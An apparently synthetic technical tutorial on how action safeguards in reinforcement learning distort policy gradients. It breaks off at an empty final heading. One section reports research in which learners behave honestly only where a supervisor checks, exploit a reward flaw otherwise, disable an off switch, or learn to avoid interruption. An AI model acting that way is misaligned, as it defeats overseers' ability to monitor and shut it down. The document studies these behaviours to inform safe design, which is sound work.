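# How clipping, projecting or truncating an exploring policy's actions distorts its policy gradient

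## Policy gradients, random exploration and safety limits on actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its surroundings (for example, a robot's joint angles and speeds), takes an *action* (a set of motor torques) and receives a numerical *reward*. The *return* is the total reward from some moment onward, usually with later rewards discounted. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. Training adjusts the policy's parameters, written $\theta$, to increase the average return.

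An agent that always takes the action it currently estimates to be best never learns how good the others are, so most methods make the policy random. A *stochastic policy* $\pi_\theta(u \mid s)$ is a probability distribution over actions $u$ for each state $s$. When actions are real numbers, the distribution is usually a Gaussian. A neural network outputs its mean, and the agent samples an action from it. Policy-gradient methods then adjust the parameters $\theta$ to make sampled actions that turned out well more probable.

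A Gaussian policy, however narrow, gives some probability to every interval of the number line, so it will sometimes propose an action outside any bounded set. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, pointed out that practitioners routinely use such policies with motors and simulators that accept only a bounded range. The policy's mean can also lie outside that range. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, trained a simulated body with 80 muscles to walk, with each muscle taking a command between 0 and 1. After training, 82% of the means lay outside that range, and 89% of the commands that reached the muscles were within 0.05 of a bound. With the randomness switched off, 84% of the commands were still that close to a bound.

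### Proposed and executed actions

If some actions are dangerous, something has to intervene between sampling an action and executing it. The *proposed action* $u$ is the one the learner samples from its own distribution, before any safety rule is applied. The *executed action* $a$ is the one that reaches the environment. The *safe set* contains the actions allowed in a given state, and a *safeguard* is any mechanism that turns proposed actions into executed actions inside the safe set.

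In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) distinguish this kind of hard guarantee from soft constraints, such as a penalty in the reward, which the agent can violate and usually does early in training. They also note that a safeguard can only allow actions it can verify as safe, so it may exclude some safe actions.

Suppose the safe set runs from −1 to 1 and the agent proposes 1.7. The main options are these:

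- Clipping moves the proposal to the bound it overshot, here 1.
- Projection finds the nearest point of the safe set, which can have a complicated shape and change from state to state (on a fixed interval this is the same as clipping).
- Rejection throws the proposal away and draws again until one lands inside.
- Truncation restricts the original distribution to the safe set, rescales it to total probability one, and samples from the result.
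- Squashing passes every proposal, safe or not, through a smooth function with bounded output, such as tanh, which turns 1.7 into about 0.94.
- Masking strikes the forbidden options off the menu before the draw, typically by setting their probabilities to zero in a finite list.

Krasowski and colleagues' survey also covers replacement, which swaps an unsafe proposed action for either a random safe action or the output of a failsafe controller.

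These methods can be compared on a small numerical problem in which the agent makes one decision and then stops. Its policy is a Gaussian with mean $\mu = 0.5$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 1$. The safe set runs from −1 to 1, and the reward is the executed action plus 10. About 31% of proposals land above 1 and about 7% below −1, so the safeguard intervenes on more than a third of the draws. The best safe action is 1, so a sound learning signal should push $\mu$ upward. The reward includes the constant 10 because it changes some faulty gradient estimates but leaves correct ones unchanged on average. It does not affect which action is best.

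### The score-function estimator

Take a single decision with no safeguard, and let $R(u)$ be the reward for action $u$. The average reward is $J(\theta) = \int \pi_\theta(u) R(u)\,du$. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \int R(u)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(u)\,du = \int \pi_\theta(u)\,R(u)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u)\,du = \mathbb{E}\big[R(u)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u)\big].$$

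The last expression is an average over the policy's own draws, so the agent can estimate it by sampling. The agent acts, records the reward, multiplies it by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u)$, and averages the results over many tries. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u)$, called the *score*, is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that draw more probable. For a Gaussian, the score with respect to the mean is $(u-\mu)/\sigma^2$. This method is the *score-function estimator*, also known as the likelihood-ratio estimator or REINFORCE. It never differentiates the reward, so the reward function can be a black box and can be discontinuous.

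The same recipe covers a long sequence of decisions. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives the argument step by step. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of policy terms and environment terms, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment terms drop out of the gradient because they do not contain $\theta$. What remains is the score of each action times the return that followed it. The learner needs no model of the environment. (The safeguard can count as part of that unmodelled environment or as part of the policy, and the choice settles whose score belongs in the formula.)

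The score has one property on which much of the rest depends. Averaged over the distribution it belongs to, it is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u)\big] = \int \pi_\theta(u)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(u)}{\pi_\theta(u)}\,du = \nabla_\theta \int \pi_\theta(u)\,du = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all actions always sum to one, so any changes in them sum to zero. The learner can therefore subtract a *baseline*, any quantity $b$ that does not depend on the action, from the reward without changing the average gradient, because the extra term averages to $b \times 0$. Subtracting a baseline can greatly reduce the noise in the gradient estimate.

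Without the safety interval, every proposal in the numerical problem goes through unchanged, so the average reward is $\mu + 10$ and its true gradient with respect to $\mu$ is exactly 1. At $\mu = 0.5$, a single estimate of that gradient is $(u+10)(u-0.5)$, which has mean 1 but a standard deviation of about 10.6. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5, the average reward, from each reward keeps the mean at 1 and reduces the standard deviation to about 1.4. Getting the standard error down to 0.1 takes roughly 11,000 draws without the baseline and 200 with it.

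In a problem with many states, the natural baseline is the *value function* $v(s)$, the average return from state $s$ when the agent follows its current policy. The action value $q(s,u)$ is the same average with the first action fixed at $u$. Their difference, $q(s,u) - v(s)$, is the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Nobody knows these functions exactly, so most methods train a second network, the *critic*, to predict values from experience. Lee warns that advantage estimates from an imperfect critic may be wrong on average. Statements that an estimator is unbiased therefore assume exact returns or advantages, and in a real training run the critic introduces some error before any safeguard is applied.

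The proof that the score averages to zero requires the draws and the score to come from the same distribution. If an agent learns only from the draws inside the safe set but scores them with the full Gaussian, this condition fails and the constant 10 no longer cancels.

The score-function estimator also requires the edges of the distribution to stay fixed as $\theta$ changes. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where they move. Suppose $x$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and $\theta$ and the reward is $x$. The average reward is $\theta/2$, so the true gradient is $+\tfrac12$. But the score inside the interval is $-1/\theta$, so the estimator averages $-\tfrac12$, which has the wrong sign however much data is used. This error arises when a safe set's bounds depend on the policy's parameters, not when they vary only with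 the state.

### The pathwise estimator

There is another route to the gradient. Write the Gaussian draw as $u = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. The randomness now sits in $\varepsilon$, which has nothing to do with $\theta$, so the derivative can go straight inside the average:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[q(s,u)\big] = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial q(s,u)}{\partial u}\,\nabla_\theta u\right], \qquad \frac{\partial u}{\partial \mu} = 1, \quad \frac{\partial u}{\partial \sigma} = \varepsilon.$$

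(Here $q$ stays fixed as a function while $\theta$ moves the draw.) This is the *pathwise estimator*, or reparameterisation trick. In the numerical problem without its safety interval, the reward has slope 1 everywhere, so every draw gives a gradient estimate of exactly 1, with no noise.

Unlike the score-function estimator, the pathwise estimator requires the sampled action to be a differentiable function of the policy parameters, and it requires the derivative of the return with respect to the action. Environments almost never provide that derivative, so learners usually use the critic's derivative instead, including its errors. A differentiable simulator is another option. The method in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) backpropagates the derivative of the reward through the simulator and then through the safeguard. In either case, the safeguard's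 derivative is a factor in the chain-rule product, so the product is zero if the executed action does not respond to small changes in the proposed action.

The pathwise estimator is often less noisy than the score-function estimator, but Mohamed and colleagues found no ranking that always holds. The upper bound on the pathwise estimator's variance depends on how steeply the function can change, and for sharply peaked functions this estimator can be the noisier one.

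REINFORCE uses the score-function estimator. A2C (advantage actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) also use it, weighting the score by an estimated advantage, as Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3 use the pathwise estimator. SAC draws a random action and differentiates the critic through the draw. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) have to rebuild this step for constrained policies in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*. TD3 has a deterministic policy and adds noise to its actions only for exploration. Its policy update uses no noise, so it differentiates the critic directly with respect to the policy network's output.

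The word "clipping" can cause confusion with PPO, which clips a probability ratio rather than actions. PPO reuses each batch of experience for several updates, and it tracks the ratio between the new policy's probability density for a stored action and the old policy's. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, clip this ratio to a band such as 0.8 to 1.2, which removes the incentive to push it further in a single round. The agent can still propose an action of 40, and Lee writes that PPO's clipping "is not a safety filter". Ratio clipping can also distort the gradient, and *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) contains bounds on that distortion. A skewed gradient in a safeguarded PPO run therefore has at least two possible causes, the safeguard on actions and the ratio clipping.

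### Four things that go by the name of "bias"

The *bias* of a gradient estimator is the difference between its average and the true gradient of a stated objective. The uniform distribution with the moving edge is an example. The objective must be stated when a safeguard is in place, because different safeguards produce different action distributions. Clipping the Gaussian in the numerical problem gives the *clipped policy*, which has a lump of 31% of the probability at exactly 1. Truncating it gives the *truncated policy*, which has no lumps. The two policies have different average rewards, so the same $\mu$ and $\sigma$ have two different true gradients, and an unbiased estimator of one is biased for the other.

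Fujita and Maeda proved that the usual practice of clipping actions but computing the gradient as if they had not been clipped gives an estimate that is correct on average but has more variance than necessary. Unlike bias, this variance can be reduced by drawing more samples.

A vanishing gradient is a different problem, because learning stalls even though the gradient estimate may be accurate. If the policy's mean has drifted to 5 while the upper bound is 1, nearly every proposed action is executed as 1. Moving the mean to 5.1 changes almost nothing, so the true gradient is near zero. *Beyond Distributions* (2025) lists vanishing gradients near the boundaries as a known defect of tanh squashing.

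The loosest usage of "bias" covers any change in what the agent optimises or in which actions it tends to try. *SOMA* (2026), a paper on a four-legged robot that moves stacks of objects, uses "boundary bias" for the build-up of probability at the action bounds under clipping, and says it causes weak gradients and stalled training. Neither a sampling distribution concentrated at the bounds nor a small slope means that the average gradient is wrong.

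Changing the objective can push more actions toward their bounds even when the gradient estimator is correct. PPO often includes a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy is. He and colleagues trained the muscle model with tanh squashing in three versions that differed only in this bonus. When entropy was measured on the Gaussian before squashing, 71% of commands ended up near a bound, compared with 30% with no bonus and 19% when entropy was measured on the executed action.

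## Deciding what is optimised and which action is recorded

A safeguard converts the proposed action $u$ into the executed action $a$, and a designer can treat it as part of either the environment or the policy. If it is part of the environment, the agent's action is $u$, and the environment responds to 1.7 as it would to 1. If it is part of the policy, the agent's action is $a$, and the policy is the distribution of the safeguard's output. The robot moves the same way in both cases, but the choice determines which action the training code should store after each step and later use to compute the score.

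### Why scoring the proposed action works

Let $K(a \mid s,u)$ be the probability that the safeguard executes $a$ when the policy proposes $u$ in state $s$. (Clipping and projection put all of this probability on one action. A safeguard that substitutes a random safe action spreads it out.) With $P$ for the environment's transition probabilities, the probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ is

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(u_t \mid s_t)\,K(a_t \mid s_t,u_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t).$$

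As in the case without a safeguard, only the terms that contain $\theta$ survive in the gradient of the logarithm. With $G(\tau)$ for the return, this leaves

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[G(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The gradient estimate contains no term for the safeguard, just as it contains none for the environment's dynamics. The safeguard can therefore be a black box, such as an optimisation solver, a lookup table or a human operator. The learner needs neither its derivative nor a formula for the distribution of executed actions. It multiplies the score of the *proposed* action $u$ by the return that the *executed* actions produced. On average, this product equals the gradient of the safeguarded system's expected return. Baselines remain valid because $u$ is sampled from $\pi_\theta$.

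In the numerical problem with clipping, each estimate is $(\mathrm{clip}(u)+10)(u-0.5)$, which averages 0.62. This is correct because a small rise in $\mu$ changes the executed action only on the 62% of draws that land inside the interval. Scoring the executed action with the same Gaussian formula averages about −1.3 and would move $\mu$ in the wrong direction.

The derivation requires that $K$ does not depend on $\theta$. Suppose a safeguard subtracts the policy's current mean from every proposal and then clips. The executed action is then clipped noise, so moving $\mu$ has no effect on the reward and the true gradient is zero. The estimator still averages 0.68, because it leaves out the effect of $\mu$ on the safeguard. Redrawing from the policy after a rejection also breaks the condition, since the redraw uses $\theta$. A learned safety filter retrained between batches is a milder case.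 The filter is fixed within each batch, so the gradient is correct for the current filter, but the objective changes with every retraining.

### Safeguard in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues formally compared the two views for safeguards that project unsafe actions onto the nearest safe one. They first proved that both views have the same optimal values. In both, the policy proposes an action based on the state, the safeguard determines which action is executed, and the executed action leads to a reward and a next state. The views only group these steps differently, so a given $\theta$ earns the same return in both. Every policy over safe actions also has an equivalent policy over proposals, because projection leaves safe actions unchanged.

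Equal optima do not guarantee that training takes the same path, and for this the authors have a narrower result. It covers stochastic policies with a critic that estimates the state value $v(s)$, as in A2C. Such methods build the advantage from terms of the form

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. No action appears in this expression, so it makes no difference whether the code considers the action to be $u$ or $a$. The score is that of the proposed action in both versions. (In the safeguard-in-policy view one might expect the score of the executed action's own distribution, but that distribution has lumps on the boundary and generally no closed form. Markgraf and colleagues use an earlier result by Gros, Zanon and Bemporad that the proposed action's score gives an unbiased estimate.) Two runs that start from the same parameters and use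 the same data therefore make identical updates for ever.

The proof does not cover PPO or SAC. PPO uses the same components, so the argument should also apply to it as long as its probability ratio is computed from the proposed action. SAC differs because its critic takes an action as input, so the implementer has to choose whether that is the proposed action or the executed one.

The experiments fit this division. On a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and an energy-management task, with seven training runs each, A2C gave the same results in both views. TD3, which differentiates an action-value critic, performed similarly in both views on the pendulum, but on the other three tasks it did clearly better with the safeguard in the environment, and several runs of the other version failed to converge. The cause is that projection maps many proposals to the same action. The choice of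 view is therefore only a matter of wording for a score-function learner with a state-value critic, but it is a design decision for a learner that differentiates its critic.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that treating the safeguard as part of the environment does not reduce performance if the safety filter is *perfect*, meaning that it always outputs a safe action and never alters an action that was already safe. An action is safe if the next state lies in the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. If a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in the filtered environment, then running it through the same filter gives performance within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that never fails.

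The assumption is demanding because most verifiable filters also block some safe actions, which can lower the best achievable return. The theorem covers only the end point of learning and does not bound how many samples a learner needs or how noisy its gradients are.

Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters with SAC on two driving tasks in the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with five random seeds. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed no violations. Another used a neural network to estimate safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than either unfiltered baseline. Final returns under both filters matched or exceeded the baselines'.

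### Learners that ignore overrides and learners that work around them

So far the learner has stored the proposed action. Many systems store the executed action instead, and what they learn then depends on the algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies this using a model called the *modified-action Markov decision process*. It adds a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ to the states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor of an ordinary Markov decision process. This function gives the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Because it depends on the whole policy, it can represent a supervisor who inspects the policy before allowing it to act, as well as a fixed constraint or a broken motor.

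Their main examples are algorithms that keep a table $Q(s,a)$ of estimated action values. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry for the current state and executed action towards a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. The algorithms differ in how they value the next state:

- Q-learning uses the highest entry in the next state, as if the agent were free to take that action.
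- Virtual Sarsa draws a next action from the agent's own policy, before any override, and uses its entry.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the entry of the next action that is actually executed, after any override.

Overrides never enter Q-learning's target. The reward and next state result from the executed action, whoever chose it, and the maximum is taken as if no later action will be overridden. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning converges to the optimal values of the environment *without* overrides. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values if its policy gradually becomes greedy, always picking the action with the highest entry.

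Empirical Sarsa's target includes future overrides, but the algorithm chooses the greedy action in the current state as if that action could not be overridden. Sometimes no policy is consistent with both the target and this way of choosing actions. When such a policy exists, the algorithm converges to the corresponding values.

Direct policy search tries out whole policies and keeps those with the highest return, so it accounts for every override, including any that a different policy can avoid.

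Langlois and Everitt built a small environment to separate these cases. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation (Sim) or for real (Real), but 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. There it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest completion earns a reward of 0 in Sim and 2 in Real, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in Sim and 3 in Real. Whenever the agent reaches Real, a supervisor first runs its policy in Sim. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. For each algorithm, all 100 training runs reached the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the environment's rules.

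| Algorithm | First choice | Action in Sim | Action in Real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Sim | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy (direct search) | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

Choosing Real and completing the task honestly in both places would earn 1.8. Direct search earns more by behaving well only where the supervisor looks. Q-learning earns the least, but Langlois and Everitt argue that it may be preferable because its constant attempts to exploit the flaw in the reward make that flaw obvious to the supervisor.

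Ignoring overrides is not always desirable. The experiments also included two grid worlds from a safety test suite by Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky on its path for a small reward, but its moves are then random 90% of the time. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone and drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Each algorithm got one case right and the other wrong because it treated both kinds of override alike.

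By choosing which action to record, the designer can decide, for each kind of override, whether the agent should account for it. If the designer stores the proposed action in the whisky world, the drunken stumbling becomes part of the environment's response to that action, and Q-learning learns to avoid the bottle. Langlois and Everitt point out that this does not work for overrides that depend on the policy more broadly, such as the supervisor who runs it in simulation. The derivation for the score-function estimator has the same gap, because an estimator that scores only the actions proposed along the real trajectory does not account for the effect of the agent's behaviour in Sim on an abort in Real.

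REINFORCE did badly in Langlois and Everitt's test. Three options give rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the override picks an option with probability proportional to $\exp(-3\pi(a))$, so it favours whatever the policy makes unlikely. The evolution strategy learned to put 65% of its probability on the worst option and earned an average reward of 0.55. REINFORCE put nearly all of its probability on the two better options and averaged −0.54, slightly less than Q-learning's −0.46. Langlois and Everitt do not specify which action REINFORCE scored. Scoring the proposed action could not have helped, because for any given policy the override's choice is independent of the proposed action and the gradient estimate would average zero.

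### Safe interruptibility

The question of which learners ignore overrides goes back to *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016). Its example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted the interruptions to change its task.

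A learner is *safely interruptible* if, despite interruptions during training, its policy tends towards the one that would be optimal if no interruption ever happened again. A learner can fail this test in a two-state example with a discount factor of 0.5. The agent can stay where it is for 0.9 per step, a total value of 1.8. It can also earn 1 per step, a total of 2 if it is never interrupted, by passing through a second state where an interruption can force it to take an action worth 0. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the second plan is worth less than 1.75. A learner that maximises its return with interruptions included therefore stays in the first state, where it is never interrupted.

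Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the interrupted policy. The same change defines Virtual Sarsa.

These results require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let each interruption fail with a small probability that shrinks over time, for example in proportion to $1/\log t$ at step $t$. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) objects that the method works only if this probability shrinks slowly enough. It proposes instead moving the agent into a virtual world during an interruption, where the agent receives simulated observations and rewards and so has no loss to learn from.

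A hard safeguard creates a more basic problem because every interruption must succeed. The agent never executes a forbidden action, so Q-learning never updates that action's entry in the table, and the convergence theorems do not cover this case. If the entry starts too high, the greedy policy will keep proposing the action indefinitely, and the inflated value will spread to the states that lead to the one where it is proposed.

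Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods such as REINFORCE can be made safely interruptible. The derivation at the start of this section gives part of the answer. An estimator that scores the proposed action follows the gradient of the return *with* interruptions, so training with it in the warehouse example would lead the robot to stay indoors. The gradient is correct for the safeguarded system, but following it can lead the agent to avoid the safeguard. Whether that is a fault depends on what the designer wanted. Designers usually want a robot to avoid places where a collision filter has to brake, but they usually don't want it to avoid a human supervisor.

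El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) extended the question to several agents in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, Adam often brakes his self-driving car by hand, but not when Bob's car is close behind. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to tailgate. They proved that Q-learning is no longer immune to interruptions in this setting when each agent sees only its own actions, because interrupting one agent changes the rewards of another.

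El Mhamdi and colleagues propose telling every agent when an interruption has occurred and dropping those steps from the data. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that removing interrupted histories can introduce a bias. El Mhamdi and colleagues agree that this can happen in general. For example, if interruptions happen only on arrival in one state, dropping them makes that state look unreachable. Their proof works because, in their model, the chance of an interruption depends on the current state and actions, not on what follows. The result applies to tables of action values, not to a policy-gradient learner, whose scores would no longer average to zero over the remaining steps.

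### What happens when the safeguard is removed

A policy that is optimal with its safeguard in place may be useless or dangerous without it. In the numerical problem with clipping, the average reward keeps rising as $\mu$ grows, so training can carry the mean to 5. If someone then removes the clipping, the agent executes actions around 5. Training has still worked correctly, since the objective does not favour a proposal of 1 over a proposal of 5. The theorem of Oh and colleagues is limited in the same way, because it guarantees only the performance of the policy and the filter together.

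Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured the effect in *Safety Filtering While Training* by using PPO to train a simulated Crazyflie drone to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The drone's allowed region was 5% smaller than the figure, so perfect tracking would take the drone outside it. Their filter planned 20 steps ahead and changed each unsafe command as little as possible. They trained each version with five random seeds and tested it from 100 starting states, with and without the filter. The highest possible return was 250.

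The standard policies were trained without the filter, some with a penalty $\beta$ for each violation. The filtered policies were trained with the filter and with a penalty, weighted by $\alpha$, for each correction. They always started from states that the filter could certify as safe.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, $\beta = 0$ | 200.2 | 222.1 |
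| Standard, $\beta = 0.1$ | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Standard, $\beta = 1$ | 199.1 | 206.8 |
| Filtered, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filtered, $\alpha = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filtered, $\alpha = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filtered, $\alpha = 100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy that performed best with the filter ($\alpha = 1$) lost about 85% of its return when the filter was removed. Policies with a penalty weight of 10 or more kept their average return. No policy in the comparison violated the constraints with the filter in place, but all of them did without it, although larger penalties reduced the number of violations. The standard policies, by contrast, scored higher without the filter, partly because they could then leave the allowed region.

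All the policies trained with the filter also had correction penalties and safe starting states, so the table cannot isolate the effect of training with a filter alone. The policy with $\alpha = 0.1$ comes closest to that case, and it did worst without the filter. The results also come from only one task and one algorithm. Still, the drop from 214 to 31 is too large to ignore, and it fits what one would expect from the objective. Anyone who plans to remove a safeguard after training needs evidence from runs without it, gathered in a setting where violations do no harm.

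### A short procedure

1. State the objective before training. Write down whether the safeguard will still be there in deployment, and whether the agent should account for its interventions or behave as if they never happened. If the safeguard is permanent and interventions should count, the objective is the return of the safeguarded system. Check also whether the safeguard uses the policy's parameters, for instance by redrawing from the policy.

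2. Log both actions at every step, along with the log-probability of the proposed action at the moment of sampling. A buffer that overwrites $u$ with $a$ loses information for good, because many proposals can lead to the same executed action.

3. Say which action the code scores, and under which distribution. For REINFORCE, A2C or PPO with a black-box safeguard, score the proposed action under the distribution that produced it, and pair it with the reward and next state that the executed action caused. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues give the same rule for on-policy methods, which learn only from the current policy's data. Off-policy methods, which can reuse older data, may store either action. But if the critic learns the values of executed actions, its target must also pass the next proposal through the safeguard.

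Before the first update on a fresh batch, the average score should be close to zero. Checking this is quick and catches many mistakes in the third step. In the numerical problem, code that mistakenly scores the clipped action gives an average of −0.17, which is detectable with a thousand draws.

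## Clipping actions to fixed bounds

A learner can treat clipping as a black box, like any other safeguard, and compute the gradient from the log-probability of the proposed action. Clipping is simple enough that the learner can instead work out the exact distribution of the executed action and use it to get a less noisy gradient estimate.

With a lower bound $\alpha$ and an upper bound $\beta$, the executed action is $a = \max(\alpha, \min(u, \beta))$. Let $\pi_\theta(u \mid s)$ be the density of the proposed action and $\Pi_\theta(x \mid s)$ the probability that it falls below $x$. The clipped policy is then

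$$\bar\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \Pi_\theta(\alpha \mid s) & \text{if } a = \alpha \\ \pi_\theta(a \mid s) & \text{if } \alpha < a < \beta \\ 1 - \Pi_\theta(\beta \mid s) & \text{if } a = \beta. \end{cases}$$

The middle line is a density, and the other two are point masses. In the numerical problem, the point masses have probabilities of 7% and 31%. The average reward is 10.33, and its true gradient with respect to $\mu$ is 0.625, which equals the share of proposals that land inside the interval.

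### Three ways to score a clipped action

Suppose the policy proposes 1.7 and the environment receives 1. Training code can multiply the reward by any of three scores:

- The Gaussian score of the proposed action is $1.7 - 0.5 = 1.2$.
- The Gaussian score of the executed action is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.
- The score of the executed action under the clipped policy is $\nabla_\mu \log(1 - \Pi_\theta(1)) = 1.14$. It is the same for every proposal above 1.

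The last option, Fujita and Maeda's *clipped-action policy gradient*, uses the Gaussian score inside the bounds and the gradient of the log tail probability outside them. For proposals below −1, that gradient is −1.94.

The table gives the average and standard deviation of a single estimate of the gradient with respect to $\mu$. The exact baseline is the average reward, 10.33.

| Score | Average, no baseline | Std. dev. | Average, exact baseline | Std. dev. |
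|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, proposed action | 0.625 | 10.13 | 0.625 | 0.70 |
| Gaussian, executed action | −1.29 | 6.57 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Clipped policy, executed action | 0.625 | 9.58 | 0.625 | 0.66 |

Using the Gaussian score of the executed action gives the least noisy gradient estimates, but they are biased. This score treats an executed action of 1 as a Gaussian draw of exactly 1, although every draw above 1 is also clipped to 1. The scores therefore average −0.17 instead of zero, and the constant 10 in the reward adds about −1.7 to the gradient estimate. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (Eisenach, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes this practice as off-policy, meaning that the data come from a different distribution than the one in the formula.

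An exact baseline corrects the sign here, but the estimate is still 27% too small. Real baselines have some error, and the error needed to flip the sign of the average estimate shrinks as the mean moves outward. At $\mu = 0.5$, the baseline has to be 2.7 too low to flip the sign. At $\mu = 3$, it only has to be 0.003 too low, because the executed action is nearly always 1 and its Gaussian score is −2.

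The error also affects exploration. The true gradient with respect to $\sigma$ is −0.22, so the spread should shrink slowly. Scoring the executed action without a baseline gives −5.7, because clipped actions lie closer to the mean than unclipped Gaussian samples do. Any constant added to the reward would make the policy's randomness collapse.

### Why the clipped-action estimator is correct and less noisy

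Scoring the proposed action gives the correct gradient on average, as with any safeguard that does not depend on $\theta$. To see that the clipped-action estimator has the same average, write $Q(s,a)$ for the value of executing $a$ and look at the upper tail. The environment receives $\beta$ for every proposal there, so $Q(s,\beta)$ is a constant and comes out of the integral. What remains is

$$\int_\beta^\infty \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \, du = \int_\beta^\infty \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta \, du = \nabla_\theta\big(1 - \Pi_\theta(\beta)\big) = \big(1 - \Pi_\theta(\beta)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log\big(1 - \Pi_\theta(\beta)\big).$$

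The left side adds up the different Gaussian scores in the tail. The right side is the tail's probability times a constant, so that constant must be the average Gaussian score of proposals in the tail. The same holds for the lower tail, and the two scores are identical between the bounds. As before, the bounds must not depend on $\theta$.

Write $\psi(u)$ for the Gaussian score of the proposal and $\bar\psi(a)$ for the clipped policy's score. The calculation shows that $\bar\psi(a) = \mathbb{E}[\psi(u) \mid a]$. The law of total variance then splits the noise of the usual estimator into two parts:

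$$\mathrm{Var}\big(Q\,\psi\big) = \mathrm{Var}\big(Q\,\bar\psi\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\psi(u) \mid a)\big].$$

The last term cannot be negative, so the clipped-action estimator never has more variance. For a Gaussian it always has less, because the score varies within each tail. Fujita and Maeda proved the inequality, and Eisenach and colleagues derived the exact gap in variance. In the numerical problem, the variance falls by about 11% both without a baseline (from 102.6 to 91.8) and with the exact baseline (from 0.50 to 0.44). Without a baseline, the upper tail contributes 10.0 of the 10.8 gap.

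The reduction in variance can be much larger in a long task, where the sampled return also contains noise from later steps. This noise does not depend on which proposal in the tail produced the executed action, but the usual estimator still multiplies it by a score that varies with the proposal. If the size of the noise does not depend on the action, its contribution to the variance is proportional to the average squared score. That average is 1 for the Gaussian at any mean, but for the clipped policy it is 0.91 at $\mu = 0.5$ and 0.13 at $\mu = 3$. Using the clipped policy's score therefore reduces this part of the variance by 9% at $\mu = 0.5$ and by 87% at $\mu = 3$.

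Eisenach and colleagues proved the result for any fixed transformation between the policy and the environment. They applied it to actions that are directions, such as where a game character should aim. The policy draws a Gaussian vector and the environment uses only its direction, so the vector's length only adds noise to the score. On a navigation task, computing the score from the direction's own distribution roughly halved the variance, at the start of training and after the policy had converged.

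### Using it in training code

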